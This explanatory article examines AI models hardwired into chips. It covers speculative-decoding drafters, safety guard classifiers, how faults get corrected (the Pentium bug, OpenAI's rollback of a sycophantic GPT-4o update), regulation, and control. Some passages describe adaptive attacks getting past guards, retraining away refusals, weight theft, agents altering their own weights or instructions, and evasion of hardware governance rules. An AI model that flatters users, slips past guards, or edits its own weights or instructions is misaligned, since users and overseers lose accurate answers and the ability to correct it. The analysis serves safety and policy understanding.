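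*A Critique of Pure Learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that much animal behaviour depends on brain structure present at birth. The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain, so it has to encode general wiring rules.

The analogy with chips fails for three reasons. A hardwired chip copies billions of weights exactly, including outdated facts and accidents of the training data that a genome would have no room for. Animals can also adjust much of their inherited wiring through experience. Finally, evolution removes bad wiring through the deaths of the animals that have it, and a speaker manufacturer can't correct its products that way.

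### A drafter can go out of date safely

Manohararajah and Thangarasa chose four jobs for their fixed-architecture chip, one of which is drafting text for a larger model to check. This technique, called speculative decoding, works because a GPU serving one user spends most of each step reading the large model's weights, so checking several tokens in one step takes about as long as writing one.

The small model, or drafter, proposes perhaps six tokens. The large model checks them at once and keeps those before the first one that differs from the large model's own output. It replaces that token with its own and discards the rest, so a step that accepts three tokens produces four. The text is exactly what the large model would have produced alone. When the large model generates text with some randomness, a different acceptance rule keeps the probabilities the same.

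The gain in speed is:

speedup = tokens per step ÷ (drafting time + checking time)

With GPT-oss 120B as the large model, drafting six tokens would take about as long as 4 ordinary steps of that model on a separate GPU, and about 0.16 of a step on the Exstill chip. If checking the draft takes as long as one ordinary step, and each round of drafting and checking produces four tokens, the GPU drafter gives a speedup of 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, which is slower than using no drafter. The chip gives a speedup of 4 ÷ (0.16 + 1), or about 3.4.

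If the drafter is so out of date that the large model rejects everything it proposes, each step produces one token, and the speedup is 1 ÷ 1.16, or 0.86. The user gets the same answer about 14% more slowly, and the operator can switch the drafter off.

A poorly matched drafter would probably still help. Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared a drafter they trained to imitate one large model, Qwen3-Next, with the general-purpose Qwen3-1.7B. Both have 1.7 billion weights.

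| | Drafter trained for Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per step, with six proposed | 4.18 | 3.32 |
| Speedup, each at its best draft length | 4.37 | 3.13 |

They measured tokens per step but simulated the speedups. Across five large models, the speedups for their own drafters ranged from 2.3 to 6.6 times, with the largest gains on mathematics and code.

Qwen3-1.7B is only a rough stand-in for an outdated drafter because it divides text into the same tokens as Qwen3-Next. If a new large model divided text differently, a hardwired drafter's proposals would no longer match the new model's vocabulary. Manohararajah and Thangarasa trained a separate set of weights for each of their five large models, which use five different vocabularies. A drafter therefore does very well on the errors test but can fail the interface test as soon as the operator replaces the large model.

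### A guard cannot

Exstill's chip would also run a guard, a model that reads prompts and replies and labels them safe, controversial or unsafe. Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested two sizes of guard on 72,229 examples in six languages. The table shows some of the results. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls if the guard misses harmful text or flags harmless text. The last two rows use harmless prompts that sound harmful.

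| | Exstill guard, 1.7B weights | Exstill guard, 4B | Qwen3Guard, 4B | Llama Guard 4, 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 on English prompts | 88.0 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 75.8 |
| F1 on English replies | 82.6 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 68.1 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, PHTest | 20.0% | 9.8% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, hardest of OR-Bench | 14.9% | 7.2% | 82.2% | 10.6% |

Exstill's larger guard was nearly as good as the best competitor at finding harmful text and raised far fewer false alarms. On the proposed chip, it would write a typical verdict in about 1 millisecond, compared with 39 on a B300 running a model of the same size. At that speed, operators could check every part of a long reply as the large model writes it.

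These are a vendor's tests of its own product, but the bigger limitation is that the examples don't react to the guard as real attackers do. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. A good score at the time of manufacture is therefore weak evidence of how a hardwired guard would perform a year later.

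The guard passes the interface test, since it takes in text and returns a label. It fails the test of stable inputs because attackers choose what text it receives. The agreed label for a given text can also change when the operator revises its policy. OpenAI's open guard model handles policy changes by taking the policy as part of its prompt.

Adding a stronger model behind the guard doesn't correct all of the guard's errors. Google DeepMind, for example, uses a low-compute classifier that sends about 8% of traffic to a larger model. The larger model can overrule false alarms, but it doesn't receive the attacks that the classifier missed.

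A chip with loadable weights is much better for a guard, although even its architecture might become outdated. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed a pair of text classifiers that increased computation by 23.7%. It has since developed a system that adds an estimated 1% or so, and whose first check reads the guarded model's internal activations. A chip built to read only text could not run that check, whatever weights the operator loaded.

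A hardwired guard could still block old attacks cheaply, as long as a newer guard also checked everything it let through.

### Five applications

The same tests give very different results for other capabilities. The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Capability | Inputs change slowly? | Agreed answer? | Stable interface? | Errors caught? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wake-word detection | Yes | Yes, until the phrase changes | Yes | False alarms only |
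| Speech recognition | Sounds yes, vocabulary no | Mostly | Yes | Some, from context |
| Vehicle cameras | Partly | Mostly | Until the camera changes | Some, if there is time |
| General conversation | No | No | Mostly | Rarely |
| Military target recognition | No | Often disputed | Until the sensor changes | Only with a separate check |

**Wake-word detection** is the best candidate. People will pronounce "Hello Juno" in much the same way in ten years, and a larger model can check each detection. The main risk is a business decision to replace the phrase, such as the change to "Hello Milo".

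**Speech recognition** is only partly stable. The sounds of a language change over decades, but new names and products appear every week. A manufacturer could hardwire the part that identifies sounds and keep the part that chooses words updatable. The updatable part could then use the rest of the sentence to correct some misidentified sounds.

**Vehicle cameras** are harder to judge. Roads change slowly, but new kinds of vehicle appear, and switching cameras can alter every image. Radar may detect an object that the camera system missed, but perhaps too late to brake. Motion and distance estimation depend mainly on geometry, so they are better candidates for fixed hardware than object recognition.

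**General conversation** is a poor fit for fixed hardware because the questions people ask and the correct answers both change, and users often can't tell when the model is wrong. Taalas still chose a general chat model for its first chip. Such a chip should stay useful longest for jobs where the user supplies the facts, such as summarising a document.

**Military target recognition** has the same problem as the guard, because opponents can disguise vehicles or build decoys. The Finnish electronics publication ETN warns that a hardwired model would recognise past targets rather than future ones. Who counts as an enemy also depends on the conflict, so it cannot be determined from an image. A separate check before anyone acts could stop some false identifications, but it would not reveal targets the chip had missed.

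ETN recommends hardwired models for embedded systems, industrial equipment and mass-market products in which AI performs one standard function. The four tests mostly support this recommendation, but industrial equipment can fail the inputs test if a factory often changes its products.

### Dividing the work between fixed chips and GPUs

One system can contain both kinds of hardware. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs but has not said which work each would do.

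Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that NVIDIA has described two ways to divide similar work between its GPUs and the LPX, a rack of chips that keep a model's weights in fast on-chip memory. In one, the LPX calculates part of every layer while the GPUs handle attention. In the other, the LPX runs a complete drafter, and the GPUs run the large model that checks the drafts.

If a Taalas chip replaced the LPX, sharing each layer with the GPUs would allow much longer conversations than the HC1's own memory can hold. But the hardwired chip would be built for one model, and the operator would have to discard it when that model went out of date.

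If the operator used the Taalas chip as a drafter, they could update the large model on the GPUs and keep the old chip, as long as both models used the same tokens. An outdated Llama chip would then make answers slower but would not put old facts into them.

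## What happens when a fixed model turns out to be faulty?

A hardwired model can be faulty from the day it ships. Suppose the smart-speaker manufacturer discovers, a year after launch, that its wake-word detector often misses children's voices. Its engineers can collect recordings of children and retrain the network whichever chip they chose, but the chip determines what they can do with the corrected weights.

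| What the chip fixes | Who can install the correction | Time, after retraining | Main cost | Speakers reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, or only common operations | The manufacturer | Days | Testing and sending a file | All that go online |
| The architecture | The manufacturer, if the new network has the same shape | Days | Testing and sending a file | All that go online |
| The architecture and weights, but not an adapter | The manufacturer, if an adapter can correct the fault | Days | Training, testing and sending an adapter | All that go online, with the faulty weights still underneath |
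| Everything | A chip factory, then whoever exchanges the speaker | Months | New masks, and a new chip for every speaker | Only those that owners exchange |

The times are rough estimates. An FPGA belongs with the first row, except that engineers also have to run the design software again.

Replacing a chip is much easier in a data centre than in a kitchen appliance. Taalas's HC1 sits on an ordinary plug-in card, ten to a server, so a technician can swap one for another. Taalas claims it can turn a new model's weights into working cards in two months, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Paresh Kharya, Taalas's head of product, told the publication that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. At that ratio, chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would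 cost about $10 million. These are the company's claims, but a cloud operator could probably afford $10 million to remove a serious fault.

The speaker manufacturer has to pay for new masks and get the new chips to its customers. If it had sold five million speakers and each replacement cost $20 with postage, replacing them all would cost $100 million. If only 40% of owners responded, the bill would fall to $40 million, but three million speakers would still miss children's voices.

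### Faults in ordinary processors

In October 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that his Pentium, then Intel's newest processor, sometimes divided numbers wrongly. The Pentium chose each digit of a quotient from a built-in table of 2,048 entries, five of which contained 0 instead of 2, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Only about one random division in nine billion went wrong.

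Intel's testers had found the fault in May, and the company had quietly corrected the design for new chips, but the chips it had already sold were still faulty. At first, Intel replaced them only for customers who could persuade an engineer that they needed the accuracy. After weeks of bad publicity, and a week after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, Intel offered on 19 December to replace every faulty chip. It put the cost at $475 million. Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the fault in actual use, so the cost had more to do with customers' trust than with the harm done.

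Programmers also found a way to avoid the fault. If a divisor was risky, a program could multiply both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which kept the quotient the same but avoided the bad entries. This usually slowed a program by 1% or less. The workaround depended on engineers knowing exactly which divisors were risky, and nobody can list the risky inputs for a language model in the same way. Software companies also had to add the workaround to each program, and many programs relied on code from other companies.

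In 2019, a researcher published a flaw in the read-only code that starts many iPhones. It affects models from the 4S to the X and some iPads, watches and other Apple devices. Apple could not fix the flaw with an update because the code is part of the processor. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notices about security flaws, concluded that only replacing the device guarantees protection.

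The danger is limited because an attacker needs the phone in hand, any changes disappear when it restarts, and the most sensitive data stays protected unless the attacker has the owner's passcode or fingerprint. Other protections on the phone limit what the faulty part can expose, and a designer can build similar protections around a hardwired model. Newer chips don't have this flaw, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports that researchers have since found a different one in the start-up code of the next two generations, which an operating-system update can't fully correct either. A new version of a fixed part can still contain unknown faults, even though it removes the known ones.

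After the Pentium, Intel made its processors partly correctable. Its processors carry out complicated instructions as a series of simpler steps, called microcode. The Pentium kept its microcode in read-only memory, so Intel could not change it to work around the division fault. The Pentium Pro of 1995 also kept its microcode in read-only memory, but added a small rewritable memory with room for 60 replacement steps, which the computer loads each time it starts. Intel had added this memory to help its engineers test the chip, then realised that it could also correct faults in customers' computers. A hardwired model with an adapter similarly combines a fixed part with a small changeable one.

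Microcode updates have since eased many processor faults, including the security flaw called Spectre, but they have two weaknesses that matter for AI chips.

A correction can itself be faulty. In January 2018, some computers began restarting unexpectedly after installing Intel's microcode update against Spectre. Intel issued an advisory on 11 January and later that month told everyone to stop installing the update, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Says to Stop Applying Problematic Spectre, Meltdown Patch*. Computer makers then had to test a new version before customers could get it (MCPmag, 2018). In the meantime, Microsoft released a patch that stopped the restarts by turning off the Spectre protection that caused them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) recommends such patches for systems that already have the faulty microcode.

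The other weakness is that a correction can't undo damage. Some of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors became unstable because their microcode requested too high a voltage, which gradually damaged the chips. In 2024, Intel released new default settings in May and microcode updates in June and August, and extended the warranty. It called the August update a partial mitigation and ruled out a recall, according to HotHardware's *Intel Confirms No Recall For 14th/13th Gen CPUs*. The update could protect a healthy processor but couldn't repair a damaged one, as Windows Central's *Intel's 13th and 14th Gen CPU instability damage is irreversible* reports. Likewise, correcting a medical model improves its later advice but doesn't help patients who already followed the old advice.

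### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes how it responded:

- By Sunday 27 April, its staff had concluded from users' reactions and internal data that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, which reduced the problem quickly.
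- On Monday 28 April, they started putting the previous version back. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

Free users had the old version back by 29 April, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected paying users to have it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI corrected the fault for nearly all of them within five days of introducing it, without sending anyone a new device. With Intel's chip, about two months passed after Nicely's discovery before the company even offered everyone a replacement.

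OpenAI could act this fast because it still had the old weights, its GPUs could load them, and it did not have to understand the fault first. The engineers started the rollback on Monday and explained the likely cause four days later. They suspected a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

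The update had also passed OpenAI's checks. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. A company that relied on the same checks before making a chip would have built the faulty model into it.

Two days of public use revealed what the checks had missed, so a company should run a model publicly on GPUs, with the same rounded weights that the chip will have, before it orders the masks. The trial reduces the saving from the chip because GPU prices keep falling in the meantime. In the earlier example (a tenfold cost advantage, a fivefold yearly fall in GPU costs and a two-month conversion), a two-month trial beforehand would reduce the saving from 29% to 19% of a year's GPU bill. The company could instead order the masks on the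 first day of the trial, but it would then lose most of what it paid for them if a fault appeared.

### Remedies for a hardwired model

If OpenAI had hardwired the flattering version into chips in its own data centres, it could still have changed the system prompt, as it did on Sunday night, because a system prompt is ordinary text. But it could not have replaced the weights, as it did on Monday, without replacing the chips. It would have had to correct the flattery with the system prompt alone, which it evidently did not consider sufficient, since it changed the weights as well.

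**An input filter** blocks risky requests or sends them to another model. It is useful if the fault appears only on an identifiable subject, such as the doses of one medicine. The operator could send every question about that medicine to a model running on a GPU and leave the rest to the chip. A fault such as flattery can appear in almost any conversation, so a filter would have to redirect most of the traffic. Any risky request that the filter fails to recognise still reaches the faulty model.

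**An output filter** checks the answer before the user sees it. It can easily catch a forbidden word or a badly formed number, but flattery is harder to detect. "Your plan is sound" may be an honest judgement, and the filter has to assess the plan to find out. A filter that can do that well could write the answer itself. The HC1's speed helps somewhat, because the chip could write several answers in the time a GPU takes to write one, and a second model could choose the least flattering. An output filter also can't recover the children's phrases that the speaker's detector misses.

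**An adapter** acts on the model itself, so it is the closest substitute for new weights. OpenAI could have trained one on examples of franker answers, since flattery is partly a matter of style and adapters handle style fairly well. An adapter would have more trouble filling a gap in what the fixed layers can distinguish, which the detector may have if its training recordings included few children. An adapter also leaves the faulty weights in place, so a device that failed to load it at start-up would go back to the faulty behaviour.

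**Switching the chip off** stops the fault but also stops the service. A data centre with enough GPUs could move its users to an older model running on those, but most companies that had bought hardwired chips to avoid paying for GPUs would not have enough. In a hearing aid or a hospital monitor, switching the model off could do more harm than the fault.

**A recall** is the only remedy that removes the faulty weights, and only from the units that are returned. Until replacements are ready, the company has to choose among the other remedies.

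There must also be a way to load filters, prompts and adapters onto the device. In *AI baked into silicon*, falkai (2026) argues that the manufacturer of a hardwired chip can't send out an update if the model turns out to have a bias or a dangerous ability, so thorough safety testing has to happen before manufacture. The claim about updates applies to a cheap device that never goes online, but it is too strong for the HC1, whose rewritable memory can hold adjustments to the weights, as falkai acknowledges. Both need thorough testing before manufacture, though falkai also concedes that today's safety tests are far from comprehensive.

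### The advantages of a model that never changes

Two of these cases, the GPT-4o release and Intel's microcode of January 2018, were updates that made a working product worse. A hardwired model can't get worse in this way, so its owner won't find that an update has changed the assistant's personality.

An update also makes earlier tests less reliable. OpenAI's changes looked good separately but produced a bad model together, so a cautious customer has to test the complete model again after every release. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. A hospital that had built a product on GPT-4o would have needed five new rounds of tests that year, compared with a single round for a hardwired model.

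A little arithmetic shows how much work one round can involve. If a model answers a random sample of requests without a single fault, the sample needed to be 95% confident that its fault rate is below a given limit is about:

answers to check = 3 ÷ highest acceptable fault rate

Testers need three million answers without a fault to show that fewer than one in a million is faulty. An HC1 could generate them in about five hours, at 100 tokens per answer. Checking them would take far longer and could be very expensive, even if another model did most of the work. If the model were updated five times a year, testers would need 15 million new answers a year to keep the same confidence. With a hardwired model, they could check three million once and spend the rest of their budget on unusual cases.

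The argument for testing once also has limits, because the formula holds only if the sample resembles real use and the testers recognise a fault when they read one. GPT-4o's flattery was common enough for the public to notice within days, so a larger sample would not have helped OpenAI's testers while nobody was measuring flattery. The sample also stops resembling real use as people's requests change, so even an unchanging model needs some new tests over the years.

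A fault that stays the same is at least easier to document. The Pentium gave the same wrong answer to the same division every time, which let engineers outside Intel work out the cause. Chip companies publish lists of known faults, called errata, and Intel's 1995 list for the Pentium had 21. The maker of a hardwired model could publish a similar list, and customers could design around the faults for as long as they used the chip. If the model picks its words partly at random, the list would have to include how often each fault occurs. For a model that changes every few months, much of the list would soon be out of date.

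A hospital can get most of the stability of a hardwired model by running a fixed version of a retrainable one on its own GPUs, testing it once, and replacing it only if it finds a serious fault. Hardwiring adds protection against careless or unwanted updates, which matters mainly to customers who don't control the model themselves. Many companies buy access to a model that their supplier can alter. For them, a chip that the supplier can't alter may be the only convincing assurance that the model will stay the same.

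### What the law requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and some later changes need a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final FDA guidance from August, lets manufacturers of AI devices describe in advance which changes they intend to make, how they will test them and what risks the changes carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still need a new application.

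A hardwired model can easily comply with this guidance, since a change control plan is optional and the weights never change. The manufacturer could also use a plan for the changeable parts, such as an adapter or an output filter. It is less certain that a plan could cover a re-spin of the chip, because the guidance is for software functions. International regulators published similar guidance in 2026, and Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) notes that it does not address uses outside software. A manufacturer that wants to put new weights into a medical chip will therefore probably need a new application.

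The FDA is still deciding how to handle generative AI in medical devices. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, with comments due by 19 October. The paper sets no requirements (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026), but it raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the general model inside their product as well as their own additions. That is difficult if another company supplies the general model and updates it after the device goes on sale, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) describes. A hardwired model would remove this problem because the supplier could not update it. AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

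The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is harder to comply with when a product's model is hardwired. The Act covers most products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks, though medical devices and cars have their own rules. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers must begin dealing with vulnerabilities without delay, including through security updates, normally for at least five years.

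The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A phrase that makes a hardwired assistant unlock the front door for a stranger would probably qualify, but a tendency to flatter users or poor recognition of children's voices normally would not. The Act does not require every part of a product to be rewritable, so a manufacturer could comply by blocking the phrase in updatable software around the model. If the product had no updatable software, the manufacturer could report the weakness but not repair it, and might have to withdraw or recall the product. A completely sealed smart speaker would therefore be a legal risk in Europe from late 2027.

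Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". That is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in October 2026. Once they do, a hardwired model will not trigger the rule if it is left unchanged, but adding an adapter that the original assessment did not plan for might. A customer who adds one to another company's chip could take over the original provider's legal duties.

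The same Act requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that turns out not to comply. The maker of a hardwired model can meet this duty without being able to change the weights. But if filters and adapters can't correct the fault, the maker has to take the product out of use, while a competitor with loadable weights can send out updated weights.

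## Does fixed hardware make AI systems easier or harder to control?

Hardwiring a model keeps criminals from retraining it, but the manufacturer can't repair it either. Control also depends on who can copy the system, who can see how people use it, and who can stop that use. Fixed hardware makes some of these kinds of control easier and others harder.

### Retraining the model

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with building weapons. Anyone who has a model's weights as a file can retrain it to stop refusing, but the owner of a hardwired chip can't change the weights in its circuits. Hardwiring also prevents the model from changing those weights itself, whatever access it gains, while an AI agent on an ordinary server might get access to the file that holds its own weights and alter it.

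An adapter memory makes a fixed model partly changeable again, and an adapter that can teach the model to fill in a form can also teach it to stop refusing requests. falkai expects unauthorised changes to the HC1's adapter memory to be harder than retraining a downloaded model but possible for someone with resources, and thinks that any method would then spread. The designer could make the chip accept only manufacturer-approved adapters or leave out the adapter memory, but leaving it out would also remove the best way to correct a faulty model without replacing the chip.

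Fixed weights also don't stop users from prompting a model to give an answer it should refuse. Wording that works on one chip will work on every chip with the same weights until an updated filter or prompt blocks it. A hardwired agent could still change its later behaviour by editing the notes and instructions it reads before each task.

Hardwiring a model into a chip does little to prevent retraining if the same weights are available elsewhere. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, so someone who wants a version without safeguards can retrain it on a GPU without using an HC1.

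### Stealing the weights

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* claims that hardwiring a model into a chip makes stealing its weights 25 times as expensive. The paper bases this on a cost of about $2,000 to copy the weights from an ordinary computer, compared with more than $50,000 in specialised equipment and expertise to extract them from the chip.

The paper's other figures don't fit this estimate. It also puts the cost of a software copy at $1,000, with no equipment cost, and the increase at 50- to 500-fold. For the chip, it assumes three to six months of work and a laboratory that costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. At that rate, $50,000 would pay for five to ten days, and renting the laboratory for the whole period would cost $450,000 to $1.8 million. A thief might need it on only some of those days, and the paper acknowledges that other physical attacks could cost less than $50,000.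 Nobody has tested any of this on a real hardwired language model, so the factor of 25 is little more than a guess.

Even if the figure is correct, an attacker would pay it only once, because the extracted weights are an ordinary file that anyone can copy for free. The paper considers the barrier a practical deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train, and recommends further protection for those that cost over $50 million. For a $50 million model, $50,000 is a thousandth of the training cost, and even $1.8 million is less than 4%.

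The comparison also assumes that the thief can already use a computer that holds the weights. That is reasonable for a model on a phone or laptop, where hardwiring would probably make theft harder. But many developers keep their weights on guarded servers and send customers only the answers. If such a developer sold hardwired chips, it would give every customer a physical copy of the weights. It would also have to trust the chip factory, because the design files contain the weights.

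A competitor may not need the weights, since it can train its own model to imitate the chip's answers. An online service can notice a customer who collects an unusual number of answers, but the owner of an HC1 could collect almost 1.5 billion tokens a day without anyone noticing.

### Counting the copies

Someone with a downloaded model can make a million copies of it, but every copy of a hardwired model has to come from a factory. The developer therefore has a record of how many exist, and a government could require the factory to report its sales.

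falkai worries that cheap chips could still be numerous enough to cause harm. A small model is unlikely to give meaningful help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, but it may be good enough for disinformation. In falkai's example, someone buys a few thousand cheap devices, gets around their safeguards and has the equivalent of a data centre for running propaganda campaigns.

This looks less attractive than renting GPUs. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that its proposed laptop device would produce 10 to 20 tokens per second, so 3,000 devices would produce 30,000 to 60,000 tokens per second. Generating the same output on H100s with GPT-oss 120B, a much larger model, would cost about $27 to $54 an hour, based on SemiAnalysis's figures. The devices would cost about $570,000 just to manufacture, at the paper's estimate of $190 each in high volume. They would appeal mainly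 to someone who could not rent GPUs or wanted to avoid leaving records with a cloud company.

Faster chips weaken the argument that counting chips makes AI systems easier to control. Two to four HC1s could match the output of those 3,000 devices and would be far easier to hide. Knowing that a factory made 100,000 chips doesn't help much if four missing ones are enough for a campaign.

### Using the chips for training

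Nobody can train a model on a chip with read-only weights, and a fixed-architecture chip may have no circuits for the calculations that adjust weights. A company that buys 10,000 of these inference-only chips to answer customers' questions can't later use them to train a more powerful model, as it could with 10,000 GPUs.

However, buying fixed chips may free GPUs for training. If a company used 80% of its GPUs to serve customers and moved all of that work to fixed chips, it would have five times as many GPUs for training. falkai considers this possibility for China, which might be able to make hardwired chips because Taalas uses a manufacturing process a few generations old. falkai doubts that China would make them on a large scale, since new frontier models appear about every six months and the factories would be better used for flexible chips.

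Inference-only chips can also contribute to training, because developers train models partly on text written by other models, and these chips can produce a lot of it. A hardwired chip is less useful for this than one with loadable weights, because it can only produce text from a single ageing model.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

A developer that runs its model online can log every request and close an abusive customer's account, but it can normally do neither with a hardwired chip it has sold. falkai therefore compares hardwired chips to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

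| | Downloaded open-weight model | Hardwired chip owned by a customer | Model offered only online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modification | The user can retrain every weight | The user can change only an adapter, if the chip has one | The developer decides what users can change |
| Copying | Free and unlimited | Each copy needs a new chip | Users get no copy of the weights |
| Logging | The developer sees nothing | The developer sees nothing unless the device reports back | The developer can log every request |
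| Withdrawal | The developer can't recall copies | The developer can ask for chips back, but owners may refuse | The developer can stop the service |

Developers can control modification and copying more easily with the hardwired chip than with the downloaded model, but logging use and withdrawing access are about as hard. The online model gives the developer the most control in every row, and it can run on either kind of hardware. Taalas currently offers the HC1 through its own online service, so it can log requests and close accounts just as a company with GPUs can, but it would lose that control if it sold the cards.

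Some buyers want a chip because the developer can't monitor it. falkai mentions medical and government work, where a local chip would keep sensitive conversations out of a data centre in another country. In these cases, the developer's control conflicts with the user's privacy, whether or not the weights are fixed.

### Output too fast to read

A fast reader covers about 5 tokens per second, by falkai's estimate. At 17,000 tokens per second, one HC1 would produce as much text as 3,400 such readers combined could read in the same time.

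GPUs passed this point long ago, though. An H200 that generates 230 tokens per second for one user outpaces 46 readers, so companies already have to rely on samples and automatic checks. Measuring how often a faster chip makes mistakes doesn't require a larger sample, because the sample size in the previous section's formula depends only on the acceptable fault rate.

But a rare fault will cause more harm on a faster chip. At 100 tokens per answer, an HC1 could write about 14.7 million answers a day. If one in a million were dangerous, a single chip would produce about 15 dangerous answers a day. Catching them would require an automatic guard about as fast as the model.

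Speed matters most when a model takes actions, such as changing files or placing orders. If a person takes ten seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, a model on the H200 will write another 2,300 tokens in that time, and one on the HC1 will write 170,000. The operator can make the model wait for approval before any serious step, but then much of the chip's speed goes unused because the person sets the pace.

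### Chips that enforce rules on their own use

Several researchers have proposed chips that would check or limit what their owners do with them. Most of this work concerns GPUs and similar programmable chips, which can run any model and so need a restriction that fixed-function chips have by design.

In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann describes two fairly simple mechanisms from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. With offline licensing, a chip works only if it has a special licence. With a "fixed set", network restrictions stop the owner from joining GPUs into a large cluster. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips could also report facts about a training run, such as how much computation it used and where it took place. Ansari (2026) lists 20 such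 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and warns that engineers have examined few of them closely.

The most detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It adds a *guarantee processor*, which checks an AI chip's activity against a set of rules, and a *secure enclosure*, which protects the chip and the processor from tampering. To detect cheating, the enclosure only has to show that someone has opened it, but to prevent cheating, it has to disable the chip permanently before an intruder can get round the rules.

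*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how such chips could measure the computation used to produce a model, which regulators use as a rough guide to its capabilities. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of how much work every chip in the cluster has done, and attaches the log to any data it sends. The log has a separate entry for each chip so that work isn't counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 MB.

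A developer could try to evade a limit on operations per run by stopping just below it, then starting a supposedly new run from the saved result. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the chips delay accepting large amounts of outside data for three months, unless an auditor has approved the data. A developer limited to 10²⁶ operations per run would then need more than two years to reach ten times that amount.

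Time is the main practical obstacle. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finish building the next wave of data centres. But they estimate that new chips with the parts built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. They therefore recommend modifying the network card beside the chip first. A project to develop a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million.

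### Who may change the rules?

The designers of these chips face the same choice as the designer of a hardwired model. If nobody can change the enforcement rules, no hacker or government can weaken them, but nobody can correct a mistake in them either. If the rules can change, someone has to decide who may change them.

Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept new rules only if enough members of a named group have digitally signed them. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but any chip can check it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie describe how this might work between rival countries. In their basic version, every approver must sign a new set of rules, the rules expire after perhaps three months, and a majority of approvers can extend them.

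The rules have an expiry date because chip owners could otherwise ignore stricter rules by never installing them. There might be three approvers, each a major power or bloc. If extending the rules also required all three signatures, one approver could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Letting any two extend the rules removes that threat, but two could then join forces against the third. If one signature were enough, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones running in its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest technical ways to make this deception harder, but every arrangement leaves somebody with power that the others have to accept.

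Petrie and Aarne also consider a permanent *baseline ruleset* that a chip would fall back on when its current rules expired. It would guarantee owners the right to run small computations, so a dispute between approvers would do less damage. But because nobody could revoke it, the baseline would bring back the problem of fixed logic. They admit that if someone found a security flaw in it, its designers could not correct the flaw without the users' cooperation.

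Another option is a ratchet, which allows the rules to become looser but never stricter. Owners would not have to fear that a future government will take away what they can already do, but the approvers could not tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger.

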